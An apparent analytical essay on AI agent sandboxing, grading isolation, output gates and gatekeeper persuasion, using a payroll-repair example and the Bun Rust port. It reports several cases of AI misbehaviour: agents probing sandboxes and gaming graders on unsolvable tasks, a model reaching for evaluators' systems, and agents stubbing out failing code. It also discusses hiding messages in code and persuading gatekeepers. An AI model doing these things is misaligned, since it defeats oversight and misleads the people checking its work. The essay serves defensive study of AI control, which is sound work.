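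Even the score reveals information about the hidden tests. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it conveys at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. If the hidden tests had 100 yes-or-no answers, 16 scores could in principle contain enough information to reveal them all, while a bare pass or fail would take at least 100 submissions. Allowing one graded submission per job keeps this leak small for a single agent. Over a long training run, the updates can carry the same information into the model, so the hidden cases need replacing. The new cases also have to be hard to predict, because a sandbox boundary can't stop an agent from using a pattern it has worked out. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* lists predictable task construction as one of the places where a shortcut can enter.

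### A sealed room and a short horizon

Isolated grading makes it hard for an agent to influence its score from inside the sandbox. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) goes further and proposes a theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that is intended to have no reason to influence anything outside the sandbox.

BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, called an episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns 0. The computer runs a formally verified operating system with no outside connection.

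The argument has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward for the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens.
3. By then, all the rewards for that episode are final.
4. Therefore no effect on the outside world can help it obtain the reward it is maximising.

Most containment gets harder as the agent gets more capable, but a more capable BoMAI would only see more clearly that power outside the room is useless to it. It would still have a reason to influence the operator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it would aim for a convincing answer, which would be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

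The agent also has to learn that influencing the world outside the room earns it no reward, and experience may not be enough to teach it this. Suppose BoMAI considers two theories, one in which its reward is the number the operator typed and another in which it is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both theories fit every past episode. But under the second, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into taking some action, after leaving the room, that leads to a change in the memory.

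Cohen and colleagues therefore build in a preference for theories that need little memory. A theory that needs *ℓ* cells of memory to predict events within an episode gets an initial weight proportional to *β*^*ℓ*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. With *β* = ½, a theory that needs ten extra cells starts with about a thousandth of the weight. They hope that a theory in which the outside world keeps changing during an episode needs more memory than one in which it stays fixed until the door opens.

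They call a theory benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their theorem says that as *β* approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign theories approaches 1. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the theories BoMAI considers.
- Any theory that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one.
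- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The second assumption is the unusual one. Cohen and colleagues support it by observing that, among the better agents on a public leaderboard, memory use grew with the size of the environment. They present this as a proof of concept, and it is slight support for a claim about agents at or above human level. The first assumption makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. The theorem's guarantee also applies only "eventually", so it doesn't cover the early episodes, when the agent may still hold a dangerous theory.

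The obvious objection is that the room may not be secure. If BoMAI could get a signal out before the door opened, step 2 of the argument would be false. Outside help might then raise the current reward, and the agent would have a reason to seek it. Sceptics in an online discussion of the design did not trust a door with a kill switch to hold a superintelligence, and the respondent conceded that if they were right, the setup was not safe. So the design can't replace a secure sandbox, but adds a second protection that works only while the sandbox holds. OpenAI's agents showed the incentive to seek outside help when they searched the internet for answers that would help with the evaluation they were doing at the time.

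The payroll company can use the same timing. If it finalizes the score before anyone installs the repair, nothing that happens to the live payroll can change that score. Waiting a month to see whether salaries are correct would measure the repair better, but it would also give the agent a month in which it could raise its score by influencing the staff or the live system. For a very capable agent, the earlier, less accurate score may be the better choice.

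Fixing the score early removes an incentive to cheat, but a model may still cheat because of its training. METR notes that the models in its evaluations cheated even though they received no reward for their scores. It takes this as evidence that they had learned to cheat for reward during training and then did the same in environments that resembled it.

### Tasks that nobody can solve

Agents seem most likely to target the reward channel when they are making no progress by legitimate means. ExploitGym, the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, contains 898 cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of them (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed in their notes to one another.

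Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved tasks and 7% among the other 700, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up. This doesn't prove that impossibility was the cause. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, and agents probably spent longer on them. OpenAI found that agents which reasoned for longer were more likely to probe the sandbox and join in the messages, and that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task.

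AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, making it impossible to solve. The model under test ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic deliberately made impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI saw no such trend in its own evaluations and attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them.

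Scoring rules often make giving up the worst choice. Suppose a solution scores 1, a failed attempt scores 0, and an honest report that the task can't be done scores *g*. On an impossible task, a shortcut that fools the grader with probability *s* has an expected score of *s*, so reporting is better only if *g* > *s*. If the rules give no credit for such reports, *g* is 0, and any shortcut that might fool the grader has a higher expected score than reporting.

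Setting *g* high creates a different problem. An agent with probability *q* of solving a hard task honestly would score better by giving up whenever *q* < *g*. With *g* = 0.2, it would learn to abandon tasks it could solve one time in ten. Isolated grading helps because it lowers *s*, so a small reward for giving up is enough.

Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by including tasks they know to be impossible. An agent gets full marks for reporting that one of these tasks is impossible, and none for saying the same of a solvable task. This works only when developers know whether a task is solvable. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it difficult to ensure that every training task is solvable as intended. In one of its runs, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but the sandbox blocked access to them.

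To be useful, an option to give up should therefore require the agent to say what stopped it. The payroll agent could have a command for ending the job and naming what is missing, such as a package that the company's mirror doesn't carry. Software outside the sandbox can check the claim by requesting the package itself, then award the points for an accurate report or send the agent back to work if the claim is false. A person can add the package, correct the task or withdraw it, so that the next agent doesn't meet the same obstacle.

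## Making the environment rich enough for open-ended work

When the payroll agent reports a missing package, its operators have failed to foresee something the job needed. A sandbox where this happens often has low expressiveness. A company can measure expressiveness as a share of the work it wants, counting each task by its value:

expressiveness = value of the wanted tasks that a skilled worker could do properly inside ÷ value of all the wanted tasks

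The measure refers to a skilled worker because a weak agent may fail even in a sandbox that has everything the task requires. The word "properly" excludes work that succeeds only because the sandbox is simpler than the real world, such as a fix that passes only because no employee in the test data has two jobs.

### Needs that appear along the way

A task usually fails if even one resource it needs is missing, so small gaps add up. If a task needs 20 resources and the operators have an independent 95% chance of having supplied each one, they will have supplied all 20 only 36% of the time.

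Operators can't list every tool an agent will need beforehand because the agent discovers what it needs as it works. *LLM-in-Sandbox Elicits General Agentic Intelligence* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to predict the properties of chemical compounds from their names. It installed a chemistry package, which conflicted with another library. It then installed Java and a program that converts chemical names into molecular structures. Someone preparing a sandbox for chemistry might have included the first package but probably not Java. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* likewise says it is hard to predict which tools a model will need for a task with many steps.

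A poor guess can also weaken security. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 41 of them, the sandbox didn't fit the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites, builds or the graphics processor while leaving the project's own files unprotected. Coding products often offer to run a blocked command outside the sandbox, and users who see that offer repeatedly may switch the sandbox off. Public reports can't show how common this is.

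### A computer and some files

The most closed arrangement gives the agent a computer and the files for its task, with no network access. Its only attack surface is the boundary around running code. The agent can calculate, analyse data, write, and program with whatever the operators installed, but it has no information beyond its training and those files.

Cheng and colleagues measured how much models gain from access to a general-purpose computer. They gave seven models the same container, with Python, common scientific libraries and tools for running commands, editing files and submitting an answer. The problems covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and following exact instructions. The researchers compared each model's results with its answers without the computer.

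Six of the models improved in 31 of their 36 comparisons. GPT-5 rose from 87.8% to 97.9% in mathematics, and Qwen3-Coder, a smaller model specialised in programming, rose from 17.9% to 42.1%. But GPT-5 fell from 55.8% to 49.0% in biomedicine. The seventh and smallest model, Qwen3-4B, did worse in five of the six fields. It took almost twice as many turns as the others and rarely used the computer. After reinforcement learning inside the sandbox, it did better there in all six fields, so the benefit of a rich environment depends partly on whether the agent has learned to use it.

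The containers had internet access, so the results don't apply exactly to a closed sandbox. The six stronger models fetched something from outside in 18.4% of their turns on chemistry but only 0.2% on long documents. In mathematics, 43.4% of their turns involved computation. A closed sandbox would therefore probably keep most of the benefit for long documents and much of it for mathematics, but lose more in chemistry.

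Long documents also produced the largest saving in tokens, the short pieces of text a model processes. Qwen3-Coder used about 103,000 tokens per question with the documents in its prompt, and about 13,000 when it could search them as files. Across all six fields, the four models that Cheng and colleagues measured used 0.49 to 0.84 times as many tokens with the computer as without it. Those averages depend heavily on the long documents, because in 17 of the 20 other comparisons the models used more tokens with the computer. DeepSeek's chemistry answers, for example, went from 3,600 tokens to 22,000.

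### Fixed copies of packages, documents and web pages

The container image took up only 1.1 gigabytes because the models could download whatever it lacked. Cheng and colleagues cite a collection of programming tasks that needs up to 6 terabytes because each task has its own prepared image. An operator who blocks network access can save space by keeping one read-only snapshot of packages and manuals that all tasks share.

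A snapshot makes most ordinary programming possible, but it goes out of date. Software that works with last month's packages may fail on company machines that have newer ones, and the snapshot will lack recent security fixes. The snapshot may also contain a malicious package, which could attack the sandbox from inside but would have no live connection to its author.

Operators can store part of the web in a similar way. A program visits chosen pages and records them, and a server in the sandbox returns the recording when the agent requests the same address. The agent can then look up a technical standard or compare published accounts of a fault. But the server can only answer requests that the program made while recording, so most searches, logins and forms won't work.

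The replay server adds code that the agent could attack, and recorded pages can contain planted instructions. However, operators can inspect the fixed collection of pages before the agent starts and remove any that reveal answers, and nobody outside can change the collection during the run. Cheng and colleagues gave their models access to the live internet and had to reword test problems to prevent cheating.

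### Replicas of websites and offices

A working replica of a website keeps its own records, so the agent can submit a form and then deal with the consequences. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab, has 108 computer tasks and 31 replica websites, including email, a bank, team chat and a visa application service. It uses replicas because live sites change their layouts, block automated visitors and can't return to the same starting state for every run.

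In one task, the agent files a travel expense claim. It has to follow the company's guide, match receipts in an email account with charges at the bank, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. A language model plays the user and answers only from facts the developers supplied.

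Skilled people need a median of about 1.6 hours per task. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the models tested for the June 2026 release, completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. These scores measure the agents, not the expressiveness of the environment, and newer models may do better. The environment appears to support nearly everything in the benchmark, since two people worked through each task from start to finish in the same environment and the developers removed tasks that remained infeasible.

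Real office work is messier than the benchmark's tasks. Companies rarely publish their procedures, so trained annotators devised about 90% of the tasks from tutorials, online discussions and their own experience. The simulated user knows a fixed set of facts and can't ask a colleague. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes running the benchmark with one model as the agent, the simulated user and the judge of some results. If that model tends to misunderstand certain requests, it could make the same mistake in all three roles.

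Replicas also add software that an agent can exploit. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a search for ways to earn credit by altering a site's files or browser storage instead of doing the task. Its agents could also browse the open web, so the environment wasn't completely closed. But a replica can make a serious mistake harmless. In one test, an agent pushed a project to the code-hosting service GitLab with a secret key still in it. On a private replica, developers can learn of the fault without exposing the key to outsiders.

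### A simulated company network

Some work is legal only on a replica or with the owner's permission. AISI built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, to test whether a model could carry out a long cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the route crosses four subnets (separate sections of a network).

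AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, which its developer later released for anyone to run, finished in 1 of 10 attempts.

The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones because it is deliberately vulnerable, has no active defenders, and imposes no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network. AISI plans to add monitoring and live defence to later simulations.

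A company could use the same method to let an agent rehearse a change to its office network. The sandbox's outer boundary would then have to contain an agent with administrator rights on every machine inside. AISI's toolkit has one plug-in for groups of containers, one for larger simulated systems, and one that uses virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. Realistic replicas also create a risk that a model will later mistake a real system for another simulation.

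### Tools that a language model imitates

Building replicas by hand takes a lot of work. A language model can instead imitate a tool by reading its description and the agent's request, then writing a plausible reply. ToolEmu, an early and widely cited system, used GPT-4 this way. Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out that researchers also call this a sandbox, although it doesn't isolate any running code.

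Newer systems imitate far more tools. *GTM* (2025) trains a single model to stand in for many tools and reports that it works about as well as the real ones in reinforcement learning. *ParaAgent* (2026) describes an environment based on 50,011 real tool interfaces and calls live services impractical for training because of their cost, instability and privacy risks. In its environment, fixed rules reject faulty requests, a model trained on real exchanges answers valid ones, and a cache stores the replies for reuse.

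These imitations are least reliable when an action changes something. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 400 tool calls. Each model received the system's current data, the call and the tool's own code, and had to predict the reply and the updated data. The models correctly left the data alone at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but got all the new data right in only 10–23% of cases when it changed something.

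The reply often hid the error. Among calls that required at least three changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50–64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. An imitated personnel system might confirm that an employee has changed departments but fail to update the pay grade. The payroll agent would see nothing wrong, and training could reward it for work based on false records. If errors were independent, even a model with the best rate, 23%, would get three changes in a row right only about once in 80 attempts.

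The test was strict in some ways. It required exact matches, even for values such as a time taken from the clock, and the main results came from models with extended reasoning switched off. But it gave each model the tool's code, which an operator could run to get the right answer. Imitating a tool is most useful when nobody has its code, and the model then has less information to work with.

Simulated tools are more realistic when they are based on observations of the real tool. *MCP-Persona* (2026) simulated personal applications using records of how the real ones behaved. On two measures of text similarity, the simulations' replies were about three times as close to the real replies as those from simulations based only on documentation, which tended to return generic error messages.

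A tool imitated by a model can't damage the real service, but the model reads text that the agent has written. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) includes a prompt that has one small model produce both the tool's result and the agent's reward, so an agent might learn to word its requests to get a higher reward. A shared cache of replies like the one in *ParaAgent* could also let agents signal to one another. Imitated tools are therefore better suited to practice than to work whose results must be correct.

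### Changes that can be undone

When an agent has to work on a company's actual files, the operator can let it change a copy and decide later whether to apply the changes. Most systems that do this use copy-on-write, in which the agent sees the original files and the system copies a file only when the agent first changes it. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a file system that gives each line of work its own branch, so an agent can try several approaches. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) extends the idea to tools that keep large data files, such as databases. Programmers often separate agents' work with a feature of the version-control program Git, but that feature copies every file and works best with text.

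Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also saves a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. If a command does damage, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else.

YoloFS was tested with Claude Code on 11 tasks where a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. In one, a data-migration script also emptied data files and deleted a folder. The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks, including the migration. In the other 3, it thought the changes were part of the job, but the user could still reject them. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was much easier to notice than it would be in the payroll program.

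YoloFS also deals with needs that nobody foresaw. When a command tries to open a file outside the project, YoloFS can pause the command and ask the user about that file. On 112 simple file operations, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and average interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Users still have to judge each request, but they can learn more from a file's name than from a long command.

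These systems add code that must be trusted. YoloFS adds about 2,700 lines of C to the host's kernel, and all of the agent's file operations go through them. Staff may also edit the original files while the agent is working on its copy. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a system that merges the two sets of changes and applies them only after approval. Two edits can merge without apparent conflict and still contradict each other, for instance if one changes a tax rule and the other relies on the old version.

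Restoring files can't reverse a payment, unsend an email, or make an agent forget a password it has read. YoloFS therefore blocks access to sensitive files in advance.

### Live access through a proxy

The agent needs the real service when information must be current or an action must have a real effect. The company can provide access through a proxy that enforces limits, as it does for GitHub. But the attack surface then includes everything the service lets that account do, and the operator can't reset the service after a mistake.

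### Ten resources for a software migration

Suppose the payroll company wants an agent to move its program and records from an old database to a new one. The company could supply the resources as follows.

| Resource | Treatment | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and its history | snapshot | a copy it can edit |
| Packages for the new database | snapshot | approved versions, read-only |
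| Manuals for both databases | snapshot | stored documents |
| Structure of the old database | snapshot | table definitions without employee records |
| Employee records | replica | invented records with realistic formats and errors |
| The old payroll system | replica | a running copy filled with the invented records |
| The bank's payment service | replica | a program that checks payment files but moves no money |
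| Current tax rates | broker | read-only access to one official website |
| Staff who know the unwritten rules | broker | answers through a monitored message channel |
| The live payroll database | refusal | nothing |

With these resources, the agent can write the conversion program, run the old and new systems side by side, and compare every payslip. It can ask why one department has an odd overtime rule. If a conversion script deletes the wrong table, the agent can restore the copy and try again.

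The invented records will still miss some oddities in the real ones. If one real record in 500 has an oddity that the invented records lack, a payroll of 3,000 employees will have about six. The company can look for them by running the finished conversion program on the real records in a second sandbox that the agent can't reach. It can then describe any failures to the agent without names or salaries, though even these descriptions reveal a little about the records.

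The agent can't carry out the final switch, because it has no access to the live database. It also can't confirm that the real bank will accept the new payment files, since the replica applies only the rules its builders knew about. The agent therefore can't complete the whole migration inside the sandbox, but if the company separates preparation from the final switch, the agent can do most of the preparation and staff can make the switch during a planned pause. Dividing jobs this way can make the sandbox more expressive without giving the agent more access to outside systems.

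### Work that depends on the outside world

Some jobs require access to the real world. A simulated laboratory can return only results that follow from what its builders already know or assume, so it can't show whether a new compound is toxic in a way nobody predicted. A simulated supplier can help an agent practise a negotiation but can't commit the real supplier to a price. A stored copy of the news doesn't cover events after its date.

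Critics of sandboxing can argue that most economic value lies in work like this. Even the payroll repair is worth nothing until somebody installs it. Defenders can reply that much research and engineering consists of reading, calculating, programming and testing, which can all be done inside a sandbox.

Benchmarks only partly support the opposing claim. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields, all run in reproducible sandboxes. *OSWorld 2.0* uses wages to estimate the economic value its tasks represent. Document preparation accounts for 23.8% of that value, software and databases for 17.8%, and finance and operations analysis for 16.3%. These collections show that many kinds of professional work can fit in a sandbox. They don't show what share of the economy would fit, because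 their developers had to choose tasks that fit.

The benefit also depends on how much of a project's time goes into work outside the sandbox. If a share *f* of the time goes into work that an agent could do inside, the project could become at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, however fast the agent is. A software project with *f* = 0.9 could become up to ten times as fast. A drug project that spends 80% of its time on laboratory work and trials, so that *f* = 0.2, could become at most 1.25 times as fast.

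Most of an agent's value probably depends on the outside world at some point, but the agent doesn't always have to be the one acting there. It can design an experiment for people to carry out, then analyse the results they return as files. This works well when the exchanges are few and easy to check, but poorly for negotiation, because each message depends on the previous reply and a person reviewing each one would end up doing much of the negotiating.

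## Getting useful work out safely

Once the company installs the payroll repair, the agent's sandbox no longer limits what the repair can do, so even a perfect boundary around the agent won't protect the company from a serious mistake in the repaired program or from something the agent hid there. The output gate is also harder to design than the boundary, because it has to accept work that nobody could describe in advance, whereas the boundary can refuse everything that isn't on a list.

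### One program on its way out

In May 2026, agents wrote a program large enough to try out most stages of such a gate. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Claude translate Bun, a toolkit he created for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The job took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He was guarding against mistakes, not against an agent trying to smuggle something out, so his account is better evidence about ordinary faults than about sabotage.

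A gate first has to settle what the agent has submitted by copying only the declared files out of the sandbox, as in isolated grading. This also copies any faults in those files.

Format checks then reject files of the wrong type, size or structure. They matter because the software that opens a file may have faults. Babcock and colleagues list a flaw in a common image library that could let a malformed picture run code, and terminal programs that could run commands in the text they displayed. The company can accept only plain text, remove control characters, and open everything in a second sandbox. The compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, applies a stricter check. It found about 16,000 errors in Bun's Rust code. When Sumner's agents had to make the code compile, they replaced some failing functions with empty stand-ins, which can compile while doing nothing.

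Scanners look for known problems, such as passwords, previously seen malware, and unapproved packages. A scanner would probably find a bank password that the agent had copied into a comment, but it would probably miss the same password if it were encrypted, or malicious code unlike anything in its records.

Tests show how the program behaves on chosen cases. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the same suite could check both the old and new versions. On one Linux system, the suite made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the port into Bun's main code only after the whole suite passed on all six platforms. *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, a Dutch trade-press article in Techzine, reports a complaint that the developers had changed some tests to suit the Rust version. Sumner says no tests were skipped or deleted, which doesn't rule out edits. Some edits may have been reasonable,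 since one old test expected an error on deeply nested input that the new version could handle. A gate should send any change to the tests to a person for review, separately from the program.

Kelley (2026) objected in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code could not be relied on to check a million new lines. Kelley created Zig and is openly hostile to Bun's way of working, but he is right about the limits of the tests. Bun's developers later fixed 19 bugs that the port had introduced. In one, a step ran in the debug version but was missing from the release version, so tests of the debug version would not have caught it.

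Review can catch faults that no test exercises. At least two other copies of Claude examined each change. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. One fault they caught would have released the same memory twice, in code that compiled and looked plausible. Sumner also read a lot of the code himself and checked that the reviewers were finding real discrepancies. But reviewers that run on the same model as the author may miss the same faults, and if training has given that model a bad motive, the author and the reviewers may both have it.

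A limited trial exposes the program to real conditions before mistakes can do much damage. Prisma, a company that hosts other people's software, ran the same memory-leaking script on the last Zig version and on a trial build of the Rust version. The Zig version passed 900 MiB of memory (a MiB is about a million bytes) after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at about 118 MiB in 4,096 rounds.

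The payroll company could run its old and new programs side by side for one department. If errors occur at random and 600 payslips contained no new ones, a standard calculation would put the error rate below about 3 ÷ 600 = 0.5% with 95% confidence. But an agent that wanted to cause harm could write code that works correctly until a certain date, and a trial that ended before then would not detect the problem.

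Bun (2026) announced the first stable release of the Rust version on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge, although Claude Code had been using the port since June. Full use exposes a program to conditions that no trial included. The payroll company should therefore have someone watch for wrong payslips and keep the old program ready to restore, although restoring it won't recover money already paid out.

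### What a limit on size proves

An operator can also limit how much information the agent sends out. If the agent answers *n* questions with *k* options each, its reply carries at most *n* log₂ *k* bits. For example, 20 answers with four options each carry at most 20 × 2 = 40 bits. The larger figures below assume 40 bytes per line of code and six bytes per word of text, without compression.

| Output | Size in bits |
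|---|---|
| Twenty answers with four options each | 40 |
| One encryption key | 256 |
| A message of 294 words | about 14,000 |
| Bun's original Zig code, 535,496 lines | about 171 million |
| The Rust port, 1,009,272 added lines | about 323 million |

The last row is what the agents produced. The two line counts aren't fully comparable, because the count for the Zig code leaves out comments.

With a 40-bit limit, the agent can choose among at most 2⁴⁰ different replies, or about 1.1 trillion. However capable the agent is, one reply can't contain a whole 256-bit key or a paragraph of argument. The gate has to control timing too. An agent that could choose the minute within an hour at which to give each of its 20 answers could add up to 20 × log₂ 60 ≈ 118 bits. Repeated use also increases the total, and seven sets of answers could together carry the whole key.

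An answer of a few bits leaves little room for hidden messages, but it can still be harmful. If an AI is asked which of four tax tables applies, two bits are enough to make everyone's pay wrong. Babcock and colleagues are therefore only partly right to claim in their slides that a few bits leave no room for hidden messages or tricks.

The limit gives people a chance to prepare. Twenty questions with four options each have only 80 possible answers, so people can examine every one and drop any question with an option that would be dangerous to act on. They can't examine the roughly one trillion combinations of answers, so what they do with one answer should not depend on the others.

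Nobody could prepare this way for a program the size of Bun, which is also large enough to contain long hidden messages. If one line in 100 could be written in either of two equally good ways, those choices could encode about 10,000 bits, enough for 39 keys. Anyone who knew the encoding could read the keys in the published program. Software can rewrite a program with a standard layout and standard names, which removes many of these choices but not all.

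### Making a large output trustworthy

The company could ask the agent for a machine-checked proof that the program is correct. A proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so people don't have to trust the agent or follow its argument. They do have to trust the checker and the specification, which states exactly what the program should do. The company should write the specification itself, because an agent could write one that requires only that no salary is negative, and a program that gets every salary wrong could still meet it. Many proof languages also let a proof assume a step without proving it, and the gate should reject any proof that does this.

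The Dafny proof in *Containment Verification* is a recent example, and it covers one layer of software. Larger proofs are difficult because they take so much work. Proving Bun's port correct at the rate of the seL4 kernel's proof would take more than 2,000 person-years. Agents may now write proofs much faster than people did in 2009, but somebody still has to state correctly what a million lines of code should do.

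Proof-carrying code is less ambitious. The program comes with a proof of one stated property, such as never using memory that belongs to another program, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Rust offers a widely used approximation. Its source code indicates which parts of a program may use a piece of memory and for how long, so the compiler can confirm that ordinary Rust code never uses memory after releasing it. The gate has to compile the source code itself, because the compiled program doesn't contain that information.

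The port of Bun that added this check took about $165,000 of Claude usage at Anthropic's standard prices. About 27,000 of the port's 780,000 lines are still in blocks labelled "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety. Memory safety is also only part of what the payroll company needs, since a memory-safe program can still pay the wrong person.

The company can also run the new program in a separate restricted environment for as long as it is in use. The payroll program needs to read working hours and write a payment file, but it doesn't need network access. Separate software could reject any payment file whose total is more than 3% above last month's. If last month's payroll was $12 million, that would limit the increase to $360,000 whatever the code contained, though the program could still overpay one person and underpay another.

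Sumner used such an environment while testing Bun, because some tests started thousands of processes or wrote gigabytes to disk. He used Linux controls to limit memory and processor time, but these don't limit disk space, so the machine still ran out and crashed several times. Enforcing the rules can add little overhead, as it does with Sandlock. Working out what the program needs, and updating the rules when that changes, probably takes more effort.

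### Persuading the person at the gate

Someone at the company will decide whether to install the repair after reading the agent's account of it, so the agent could influence the decision through what it writes.

The AI-box experiments are the best-known evidence of this risk. Yudkowsky succeeded in three of his five games, and the slides by Babcock and colleagues name another successful player, known as Tuxedage. Even if Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had been a random sample, his results would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers were volunteers in a game, so even that range may not apply to trained staff with a real system.

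Because the players never published the conversations, outsiders can't tell which arguments worked or whether a prepared reply would have defeated them. They also can't tell whether the gatekeepers took the imagined danger seriously or gave in for a reason that applied only to the game. The experiments do suggest that a determined person can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper using text alone. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues noted that nobody had yet explored countermeasures or studied how an AI might get people to open a container by accident, for example by asking someone to plug in a device whose function they don't understand.

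*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence about persuasion in general. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the change in agreement relative to the control group.

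| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

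The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from the volume of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. About eight hours of coaching on the AI that had beaten them didn't measurably improve the debaters. But when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

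Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline helps little at an output gate, where one mistaken approval may be enough to cause harm. However, the experiments didn't test people deciding whether to release a program. A reviewer can run the program, knows that an AI wrote it, and has more at stake than someone answering a survey. The AI's advantage was also a little smaller with participants who knew more about the issue.

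These results are a reason to replace free conversation with a form. The payroll agent could list the files it changed, choose the cause of the fault from a fixed set, and supply a test case that fails on the old program and passes on the new one. A reviewer can check every entry and has less to read, which may reduce approval fatigue. Similarly, after Sumner's agents began writing long comments to defend their workarounds, he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification.

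Babcock and colleagues suggest in their slides that information is safer when the AI controls it less directly, or produces it for a known purpose other than persuasion. By that standard, a test report the gate generates is safer to read than the agent's description of the same tests. Babcock and colleagues also consider publishing an output much riskier than showing it to developers.

A form can leave out something important, such as an odd pay rule that explains why the repair looks wrong. The reviewer could then send a written question and receive one short answer after a fixed delay. The agent might still mislead the reviewer, but without the volume and speed that gave the AI its advantage in the experiments. The form can also contain an attack on a model that reads it, just as a submission can mislead a grader.

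### Does checking cancel the gain?

If people have to check everything a capable agent produces, they might save little time by using it. Suppose a person needs *P* hours to do a job and *C* hours to check one submission, and a share *a* of submissions pass. Each accepted piece of work then takes *C*/*a* hours of human time on average, so the agent saves time only if *C*/*a* < *P*. If the payroll repair would take a programmer 80 hours, checking takes 4, and half of the submissions pass, the company spends 8 hours instead of 80. If the repairs are so hard to follow that checking takes 60 hours, it spends 120.

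Checking a result takes much less work than producing it when there is a quick test. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large numbers to confirm that they are the factors of a third, even if finding them took months. A program can check in seconds whether a staff timetable breaks any rules. Bun's port was also fairly easy to check, because the developers already had a large test suite and an old version for comparison. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the translation by hand.

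At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one person would have needed about 3,400 hours to read the whole port, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. That is over half of the labour Sumner believes the agents saved, and a second reader would have used up the rest.

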